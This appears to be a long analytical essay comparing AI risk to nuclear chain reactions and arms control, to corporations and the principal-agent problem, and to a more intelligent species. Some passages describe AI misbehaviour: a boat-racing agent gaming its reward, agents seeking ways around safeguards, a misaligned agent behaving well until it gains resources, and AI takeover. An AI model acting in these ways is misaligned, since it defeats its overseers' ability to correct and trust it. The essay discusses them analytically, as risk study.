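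### Mistakes that leave no second chance

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a fission bomb might get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse, which could burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, and later calculations gave the same result. Trial and error would not have been a safe way to settle the question, but the physicists could calculate the answer because they had equations for the energy gained and lost.

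Twelve years later, physicists with even more experience underestimated the power of the hydrogen bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test. The bomb contained two forms of lithium. Its designers knew that lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion but thought lithium-7 would do almost nothing. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb was about three times as powerful as predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The designers corrected their calculations and went on testing, which they could not have done after a similar mistake about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

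These two cases show why a developer's confidence should count for less when no tested theory supports it, and that it can be misplaced even when one does. AI developers have many measurements of existing models, but they have no equivalent of Bethe's equations that would let them rule out a disaster in a system they have not built yet. The two cases don't show whether an AI accident could be impossible to recover from.

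### How a chain reaction stays controllable

When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus may split in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape or get absorbed, and others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. As with $R$ in an epidemic, the reaction dies out if $k$ is below one and grows if $k$ is above one.

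In a typical reactor, most neutrons take about 0.0001 seconds to get from one fission to the next, so there are 10,000 generations in a second. If all neutrons were this fast, then at $k = 1.001$ the power would multiply in one second by

$$1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000.$$

No operator could react in time, even though $k$ is only a tenth of a percent above one.

Operators can control reactors because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons are late. Fission releases most neutrons immediately, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. The late ones, called delayed neutrons, come from fragments of the split nuclei, which release them about 13 seconds afterwards on average. The average time per generation is then

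$$0.9935 \times 0.0001 + 0.0065 \times 13 \approx 0.085 \text{ seconds},$$

or roughly a tenth of a second. With only ten generations in a second, the power grows by a factor of $1.001^{10}$, which is about one percent. An operator who notices something odd has time to check the instruments and insert a control rod.

This protection lasts only while the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. Once $k$ passes about 1.0065, a point called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves, and the power may multiply many times before the delayed ones arrive.

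Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in December 1942, under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of Chicago. It had no containment building, and high school dropouts waiting for the draft had stacked its bricks. Fermi ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing instead of levelling off. With $k$ at 1.0006, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down. The two-minute doubling time matches the arithmetic above for generations of a tenth of a second. With prompt neutrons alone, the radioactivity would have doubled in about a tenth of a second.

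Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding of his pile saved Chicago, and that inspectors and rulebooks could not have replaced that understanding. They admit that Fermi was gambling to some extent, because an unknown effect that appeared only at higher power might have raised $k$ faster than anyone could respond, much as lithium-7 surprised the designers of Castle Bravo. They claim that nobody can model an AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his pile.

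The If Anyone Builds It supplement also answers the objection that every self-feeding process eventually reaches a limit. It replies that a bullet's speed is limited too, but the limit is high enough to kill. If scientists cannot agree on where the danger begins, the supplement treats that as a reason to stop adding bricks to the pile. This is good advice for uranium, because physics guarantees that a large enough pile has a threshold. For AI, the first questions are whether there is anything like $k$, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and how large it is.

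The 1986 Chernobyl disaster shows that whether an off switch works may depend on the state of the system. Designers can build a reactor so that overheating lowers $k$, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. In the Chernobyl reactor, $k$ rose as cooling water turned to steam, especially at low power. The emergency shutdown button was safe to press in ordinary conditions, but during a test the operators had pulled most of the control rods out. When they pressed the button, the graphite tips of the returning rods briefly raised $k$ further, and within seconds the power surged and the reactor blew apart.

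### Whether AI research feeds itself

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. If each improvement made later ones sufficiently easier, progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which this would happen in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

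They start with algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which is higher when it takes less computing to train a model of a given ability. Progress accelerates by itself if a one percent rise in $A$ raises the speed at which $A$ improves by more than one percent, with people and hardware held fixed. After some algebra, this becomes

$$r \times s \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage growth in efficiency that developers get from each one percent growth in research effort. The factor $s$ is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, and $c$ is the number of points gained when $A$ grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

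Cunningham and colleagues estimate that $r$ is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and that $c$ is about 6.5. The condition then holds if $s$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate how close the feedback is to sustaining itself, they used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, made them four times as productive. Between February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude score they consider rose by 16 points. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. They think this figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

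This is reassuring, but the margin is small. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, less than 9. But a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of at most about twofold. That would be only 4 percent per point, too little to reach the threshold on either estimate of $r$. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence about $s$, whereas Fermi had measured the multiplication in a series of smaller piles before he built the one in Chicago.

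Even a product above one might not stay there. AI may be much better at some parts of research, such as making existing code run faster on a chip, than at others. If that code already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress has to come from elsewhere. New methods may also need bigger training runs to be useful. These limits could make an acceleration short-lived.

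In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast does not imply that progress will accelerate, because an AI system could do all of the research and still make slower progress each year if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold by a different method. Its reproduction number compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, the effects of a small improvement grow with each generation of models.

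In his model, the counterpart to delayed neutrons is the time an improvement takes to produce a better research tool. The effect of an improvement can multiply by at most about the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect could grow 2.25-fold in a year if the cycle took six months, or about 130-fold if it took one month. Faster cycles would therefore leave people less time to respond, even if each improvement helped the next one no more than before.

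Fast progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, because hiring researchers and buying chips speed up progress below it too. A number slightly above one may also be hard to notice at first. Burtsev adds that every company could be below one while the industry as a whole was above it, because companies learn from each other's advances. A company that measured only its own feedback might miss this.

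An AI that crossed the threshold into rapid improvement would not necessarily be beyond human control. A runaway reactor destroys itself through heat alone, whereas the AI would cause harm only through its own actions or those of someone using it. However, developers would have less time to find and correct faults, and governments would have even more trouble keeping up.

### What governments managed to prevent

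Attempts to control nuclear weapons began before anyone had built one. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret. He had limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by Katja Grace that Hatz reviews. Soviet spies later got into the wartime bomb project despite its tight security. Toby Ord infers from this that AI companies planning to leave most safety work until just before they build a very powerful system would not have much time for it, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be too close behind.

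In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have taken control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work worldwide, and no country could have vetoed its own punishment for cheating. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Historians also blame the plan's failure on growing hostility between the two countries, worries about sovereignty, and domestic politics. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

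Efforts to limit the number of nuclear states went much better. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said his successors in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Four countries had tested a weapon by then, and nine have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built a few weapons and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

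The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is part of the explanation. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

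It is hard to say how much the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing a danger, so the gap between his numbers and the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons does not measure the treaty's effect. The United States also promised to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, which might otherwise have built their own weapons, and the uranium or plutonium for a bomb is difficult to make. Some people want to control advanced chips for similar reasons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what stability would look like.

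Whether this counts as successful control depends on the goal, as it did for disease. Nobody stopped the bomb from being invented, and the American monopoly lasted only four years, but the treaty and other measures have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine countries. Someone who thinks that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe would consider a similar outcome for AI a failure.

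### Control or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion, though some came close. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented an explosion. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980.

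False alarms were dangerous too. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, but said afterwards that he had not been certain. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably set off the alarm.

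On one reading, these stories show that control worked. Engineers had put several safety devices in each bomb so that one could work if others failed, and both countries had people whose job was to check warnings before anyone acted on them. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. On the other reading, the switch might have failed like the other safety devices, and another officer might have passed on the warning, so the outcomes don't show that control worked.

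The absence of nuclear war over the past 81 years does not show that the risk is low. If the chance of war were a constant $p$ each year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be $(1-p)^{81}$. That is 8 percent for $p = 0.03$, which makes so high a risk hard to believe. But it is 44 percent for $p = 0.01$, so the record is quite consistent with a risk of one percent a year, which would mean a 63 percent chance of war over a century.

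The strongest evidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is that dozens of countries could probably have built them but did not. The record on false alarms is weaker evidence, because safety sometimes depended on one person's judgement. AI may also be harder to safeguard than nuclear weapons, because an AI agent might look for ways around its safeguards, while nuclear safeguards only had to restrain people and equipment that failed by accident.

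### What researchers have learned from the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when people were still arguing about what it was and who should control it. Others cover strategy between rival states, and a third group covers international institutions and treaties. The most recent group covers domestic safety rules. Several of these works propose requiring AI developers to show that risks are below a fixed level before they proceed, as nuclear plant operators must.

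Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear technology for such lessons to apply. Hatz replies that many of these works don't need the two to be closely alike. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from seeking dominance. They started with the nuclear concept, then used the differences between the two technologies to work out what to change.

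Hatz also argues that studying nuclear policies that would fail for AI is useful. Many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Its inspectors deal with physical material, whereas AI software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Finding out why inspections would not carry over has led some researchers to look for something else that inspectors could check. Hatz finds even the Baruch Plan useful, because people who propose international control of AI can point out that governments once took an equally radical idea seriously.

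This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not support every use of the comparison. We can learn from a difference between AI and uranium only if we know why a policy worked for uranium, which is close to what Bartha required. The Baruch Plan is evidence that governments will discuss a radical proposal in a crisis, but not that they will adopt one. Hatz also included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so her sample would mostly exclude researchers who examined the comparison and found nothing useful in it.

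### The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology

A nuclear weapon does one thing, whereas AI can help with almost any kind of work. In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI*, Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, says that intelligence is "much more like the industrial revolution", a broad process of growth and automation not centred on any one machine. He calls nuclear power self-contained too, so his objection also applies to comparing AI with nuclear power stations.

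Technology writer M.G. Siegler objects to the comparison because even people who fear AI accept that it has good uses, and he asks what the good use of a nuclear bomb would be. The Soviet Union put out a few burning gas wells with nuclear explosions, but nobody built the bomb for that purpose. Governments would say that its main use is to deter attack. People want AI for a far wider range of uses than these two.

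The objection is strongest against proposals to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted uranium from a power station to a weapon, but people may use the same AI model to write hospital software and to commit crimes. A country that gave up the model to prevent the crimes would also lose the software. AI's civilian uses also make a race harder to stop, because companies and governments would want to continue even if AI had no military value.

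The fact that AI has many uses does much less to address the worry about irreversible accidents, since a technology with many good uses may still have a fatal one. It also doesn't address the worry about AI that improves AI, because a model can speed up AI research partly because its abilities are so general.

AI might also do its harm slowly. The bombing of Hiroshima showed governments in a single day how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but according to several of the works that Hatz reviews, there is no similar agreement about the danger of AI. Makrehchi fears that treaties would be too slow because AI spreads so easily, but he also expects much of its disruption to resemble industrialisation, in which workers often lost their livelihoods well before most people benefited. People may also come to rely on AI for decisions they can no longer check, without any one step seeming dangerous enough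 to stop. A treaty against this gradual dependence would be much harder to write than a ban on nuclear tests, which happen on a particular day and which seismometers can detect.

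## AI compared to a corporation

Companies sell most of the food, run the telephone networks and employ most workers. People came to depend on them over about four centuries, without a vote or any single moment when they could have refused. Those who compare AI to a corporation think this history already shows what it is like to live with powerful artificial agents, but they disagree about whether it should worry us.

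### Machines made of people

The science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, his keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017 (Boing Boing, 2017). A company is a legal person, pursues goals, and can replace any of its people, even its chief executive. Whatever it produces, it has to make money, or it will go bankrupt or a competitor will take it over. Companies usually earn that money by selling their products, but Stross said they sometimes change their surroundings to bring it in, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars.

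*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the whole earth with strawberry fields. Chiang, a science fiction writer, used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea. Then he realised that such machines already exist and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses*, 2022). The people who run a company can ask the question, he wrote, but capitalism does not reward them for it.

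In The Observer's *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, the newspaper columnist John Naughton called corporations superintelligent machines that have existed since about 1600. The political theorist David Runciman develops the idea at greatest length in *The Handover* (2023), where he counts both corporations, such as BP, and states, such as India, as artificial agents. He thinks they took over the world because people could copy the same form from place to place, and he calls the burst of growth that followed "the First Singularity".

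If this is right, people have already built agents that are more capable than any individual and have different goals from the public's, and have lost control of some of them. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly gives the example of Purdue Pharma, which marketed its painkiller OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings that doctors would see. The company was eventually penalized, but by then a great many people were addicted.

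The same comparison can also reassure people. Life expectancy has more than doubled since modern states and corporations spread, and Runciman gives them part of the credit. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, he said we are very lucky to live in a world that they organise. Someone who isn't worried about AI could conclude that if companies are superintelligences with the wrong goals, then such superintelligences are mostly good for us. Runciman does not conclude this. He thinks the powers that made states and corporations so useful also enable them to kill everyone, and that the fact they haven't done so yet doesn't guarantee they won't.

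Chiang's third conclusion was that technologists fear superintelligence because they imagine it behaving like their own companies, and that their fear is no sign of a real threat. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody would infer from this that fusion power is impossible. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is a fair reading of Chiang's essay, but it doesn't refute Alexander's point, because companies and AI can both be real dangers.

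The comparison can only support one of these conclusions over the others if we know why companies have been as manageable as they have.

### Getting someone else to do what you want

A homeowner who hires a builder wants a sound roof at a low price, but the builder wants to be paid and get home early, and knows better than the homeowner what is under the tiles. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal (the homeowner) relies on an agent (the builder) who has other interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Shareholders have the same problem with managers, and the public has it with companies. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita's view that AI alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance".

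In theory a contract could solve the problem by stating what the agent gets for every possible action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why nobody writes such contracts. People can't foresee every situation, and working through the ones they can foresee takes time and money. Some things that matter can't go into a contract because no court could check them. Even a simple agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn up rotten.

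Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers are in the same position. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes like this are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for rewards that are wrong.

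Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, because her employer could charge her for it or fire her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI will need some way of consulting them too. They don't think designers could simply write the customs in, because what people expect depends on the circumstances. The vase wouldn't matter, for example, if the boxes held medical equipment that a dying patient needed.

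This argument predates large language models trained on much of what people have written. A present-day model would very likely predict that its user doesn't want a broken vase. That solves half the problem, but the mover also has wages and a reputation to lose if she ignores what she knows, and a model has neither of its own.

### How a bank defeated its own target

Even a good contract can fail if it rewards the part of the job that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention teachers who drill pupils for tests when their pay depends on test scores, and mechanics who invent faults when a garage pays them per repair.

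Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted its customers to use more of its services. It measured this by counting accounts and cards, and aimed for eight per household. Managers gave branch staff sales quotas and threatened to fire people who missed them. Many employees met the quotas by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, sometimes with invented email addresses. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. Its consultants had found that customers might not have authorised about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications made since 2011. A later review covering more years put the total at up to 3.5 million.

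The bank earned only about $2.4 million in fees from the two million or so accounts and cards in the first count, a little over a dollar each, because most sat unused. Its rules forbade fake accounts, and over five years it had fired about 5,300 people for breaking those rules, but it kept the quotas that led them to do it.

A small model shows when a target like this does more harm than good. Suppose a bank gains $v$ from each genuine account and loses $d$ from each fake one. It can't tell them apart, so it pays staff a bonus of $b$ for either. Each further account takes more effort than the last: opening $h$ genuine accounts costs an employee $h^2/2$, and opening $f$ fake ones costs $cf^2/2$, where a small $c$ means that faking is easy. The employee goes on opening accounts of each kind until the next one costs as much effort as it pays, which gives $h = b$ and $f = b/c$. Subtracting the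 losses and the effort from the gains and choosing $b$ to make the result as large as possible gives

$$b^* = \frac{cv - d}{c + 1}.$$

If faking is practically impossible, $c$ is very large and the best bonus is close to $v$. If faking is as hard as selling ($c = 1$) and a fake account costs the bank half of what a genuine one earns, the best bonus is a quarter of $v$. If $d$ is at least $cv$, the bank should pay no bonus.

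Economists reached this conclusion in the 1990s with more general models, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply it to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but has trouble rewarding it for letting other drivers in, so it may be better to reward speed less than the designer could. This requires knowing how easy it is to cheat. Wells Fargo's own investigators warned the bank more than ten years before it was fined, but the designers of a new AI system may not find out until the system cheats.

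### The company with an army

The East India Company was much harder to control than a bank. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The company then effectively governed around twenty million people or more. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers.

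The East India Company's directors in London could barely control their staff in India. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, so instructions were often out of date when they arrived, and officials there made fortunes trading on their own account. In 1769 the rains failed in Bengal, and the famine that followed killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million. Historians disagree about how much the company worsened the famine, but its officials went on collecting the land tax. Warren Hastings, who took charge in Bengal in 1772, reported that they had raised more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

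Parliament acted when the company ran out of money. In 1772 the directors asked the government for a loan, and the government attached conditions. Parliament then took away the company's powers a few at a time:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India |
| 1784 | Set up a board of ministers who could overrule the directors on government, war and taxes |
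| 1813 | Ended the monopoly on trade with India, apart from tea |
| 1833 | Ended the company's trading altogether, including its trade with China |
| 1858 | Gave the Crown its territories and its army |

Parliament passed its first law to control the East India Company eight years after the company began taxing Bengal, and its last 93 years after. In between, the company fought wars across India and grew opium, which private traders smuggled into China. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the company, which gave them a financial reason to delay. The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the company's former governor-general, for corruption and cruelty, but the House of Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial.

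The British state did bring the East India Company, which had its own army, under control. The precedent offers only limited comfort, partly because Parliament gained that control rather than the people of Bengal. Millions more Indians died in famines after the Crown took over in 1858. People who expect governments to control AI eventually should also say how much harm they expect before then. A delay of 93 years would be far too long if an AI could do something irreversible in the meantime.

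Runciman told Lewis that even the most powerful companies today lack an army and a currency, because states keep both for themselves. When Facebook announced a currency called Libra in 2019, American officials and others objected, and the project had ended by early 2022. Governments acted before the currency existed, which they had failed to do with the army.

### Why companies usually obey

A company exists only because the law recognises it. Without that recognition it cannot own a building or sue a customer who doesn't pay. The East India Company needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years, and each renewal gave Parliament a chance to demand concessions. An AI model can run on any suitable computer without legal recognition.

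The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp", so that courts could confiscate a misaligned agent's assets and dissolve its A-corp. One objection is that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to misbehave. The reply is that a misaligned agent would want resources anyway, and without A-corps it would get them in less visible ways. This seems right for an agent that earns more by staying registered, but an agent that could do without courts and banks would have no reason to register.

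Fines and taxes work on companies because they reduce profit, but they would only deter an AI system that needed money for its goals. A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance that regulators notice the offence, is more than the company gains. If regulators notice one offence in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain. The $185 million that Wells Fargo paid in 2016 was about three days' profit, but the Federal Reserve then stopped the bank from growing for seven years from 2018, and the bank paid another $3 billion in 2020.

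Governments can also punish the people inside a company. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a company that would profit from assassinating a rival's chief executive. The employees who arranged the murder would go to prison and see little of the money. Employees can also refuse an order or report it. Some of Wells Fargo's staff told the *Los Angeles Times* about the quotas in 2013, almost three years before the fines.

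This safeguard depends on what the employees want. O'Reilly notes that companies pay executives and directors in shares, so the people who are supposed to restrain the company profit from the behavior they should restrain. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, whose duty was to its charitable mission and not to investors, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Whether or not the board was right, it could do little with its legal power over the company without the employees' support.

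The safeguard also weakens as companies replace employees with AI. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models judged documents with possible signs of a safety problem. Adding one sentence that named profitability as the main objective made the models more likely to let borderline cases pass, even though it contained no instruction to ignore risk. Milder wordings, such as a request for "sound business judgment", had the same effect. The experiment was simple, with one document per trial, and the effect appeared only in borderline cases, though those are where a company most needs somebody to speak up.

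### What a thousand people can't do

The reassuring conclusion assumes that companies are superintelligent. Arbital replies that they are, but only at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of them can each work on a part. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2010, it would have lost. It could have picked its best player, but its other employees would hardly have helped. Similarly, in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

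Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains the limit by imagining a company that asks everyone for an idea and uses the best one. Suppose the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. For a group of $n$ people whose ideas are independent, the average quality of the best idea is at most

$$100 + 20\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

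The actual averages are about 131 for ten people, 150 for a hundred, 165 for a thousand and 197 for a million. Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller gain than the last. Even these figures are generous, because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and managers have to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator took for a mistake, but it helped win the game. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected the move.

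The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways of being superintelligent: thinking faster, combining many minds, and thinking better. According to AISafety.info, companies come closest to combining many minds. But ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, and no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute.

Governments can manage companies partly because officials and judges think at the same speed as the people who run them. Officials and judges are often less expert, but they can usually understand a company's plan once they see it. Parliament could take decades to regulate the East India Company because the company also needed decades to conquer India. A regulator would not have that time with an AI system that planned in seconds. Arbital adds that copies of one AI could cooperate perfectly, whereas employees work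 toward different goals and care about their own lives as well as the company's profits.

These differences defeat both the argument that AI must be safe because companies are and Naughton's claim that we already know what living under superintelligence is like. But they don't show that anyone will build an AI with all these advantages, and a system that mainly runs many ordinary copies at once would be more like a company than Arbital's examples suggest.

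### When institutions stop needing people

Companies may also have served people because they needed them, which has little to do with intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) accepts that economies and states mostly give people what they want. It attributes this partly to people voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more to institutions having needed people. Companies needed workers, and customers with wages to spend. States needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

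AI could remove corporations' need for people. For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge would lose to one that didn't, and most of that income would no longer go to workers. Workers would then have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies paying those taxes could lobby it to keep things that way.

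In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Both could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so a complete solution to the principal-agent problem would not prevent them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a real gap, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and a working economy, which a collapsing society might no longer be able to supply. But the objection is much weaker against the milder outcome, in which the economy thrives.

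Kulveit and colleagues admit that the effect of institutions needing people is hard to see, because nobody has known a world without it. The history of the East India Company suggests the effect is real but limited. The company depended on Bengal's farmers for its revenue, but this did not save them in the famine of 1770. It also depended on Indian soldiers, who could rebel, as obedient machines would not. Much of its Bengal army did so in 1857. British forces crushed the rebellion, but the company lost its power to govern the next year.

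States that get most of their revenue from oil are another partial test of the theory, since they need less tax from their citizens. Many are autocracies, as the theory predicts, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Pensioners are perhaps the most hopeful case. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them. They vote in large numbers, and they live among workers who expect to grow old and want the same treatment. Few such workers would be left if AI did nearly all the work.

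## AI compared to a more intelligent species

The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines, The Next Web reports. He calls this the gorilla problem. A review of his book, *Human compatible artificial intelligence*, quotes him on how the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, around ten million years ago. He then asks how gorillas feel about this. Gorillas cannot follow human plans, whereas regulators can usually follow a company's plans because they are about as clever as the people who make them.

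Unlike a virus or a bomb, a more intelligent species could work out what the people trying to control it were about to do and prepare for it. Campanella (2024) thinks people should take this danger seriously because something like it already happened when humans evolved.

The outcome depends heavily on whether people could control such an opponent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups who largely agree about how fast AI will advance. One group expects whoever first builds a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, which assumes that the builders can control it. The other expects the builders to lose control along with everyone else.

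Applying Bartha's first condition requires knowing why humans came to dominate gorillas. Greater individual intelligence was only part of the reason. An unarmed person has good reason to fear an angry silverback, and for most of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, people were little threat to gorillas. They became a threat once they had guns, farms, logging roads and a large population, all of which took many generations of accumulated knowledge. Luuk (2026) makes a similar point about individuals in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, arguing that Archimedes was about as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation and the results of later experiments.

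This makes raw intelligence seem less decisive, but it gives little reason to worry less about AI. A large model has already learned from much of what people have written down, and thousands of copies can work at once, so it would not need the 300,000 years that humans took to accumulate their knowledge.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how much developers can shape AI. The ancestors of gorillas had no say in what humans became, whereas AI developers choose what a model trains on, test it, and decide whether to release it. Picturing AI as a golden retriever instead of a chimpanzee would lead to a very different forecast. A species can also lose control without dying out. Mountain gorillas now number over a thousand, up from a few decades ago, because people protect them. But the gorillas had no part in that decision and could do nothing if people changed their minds.

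### Mothers and babies

Hinton argues that, as a general rule, less intelligent things do not control more intelligent ones. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* (2023), he asked a journalist to think of an exception. He considered the COVID-19 virus but rejected it because it makes no decisions and is "not in charge." The only example he accepted was a baby, who controls its mother because she can't bear its crying and cares about its welfare. He added that mother and baby do not differ much in intelligence, whereas he expects AI to be much more intelligent than us.

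Hinton does not treat this rule as proof of disaster. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said it was equally crazy to be sure that AI would take over or that everything would be fine.

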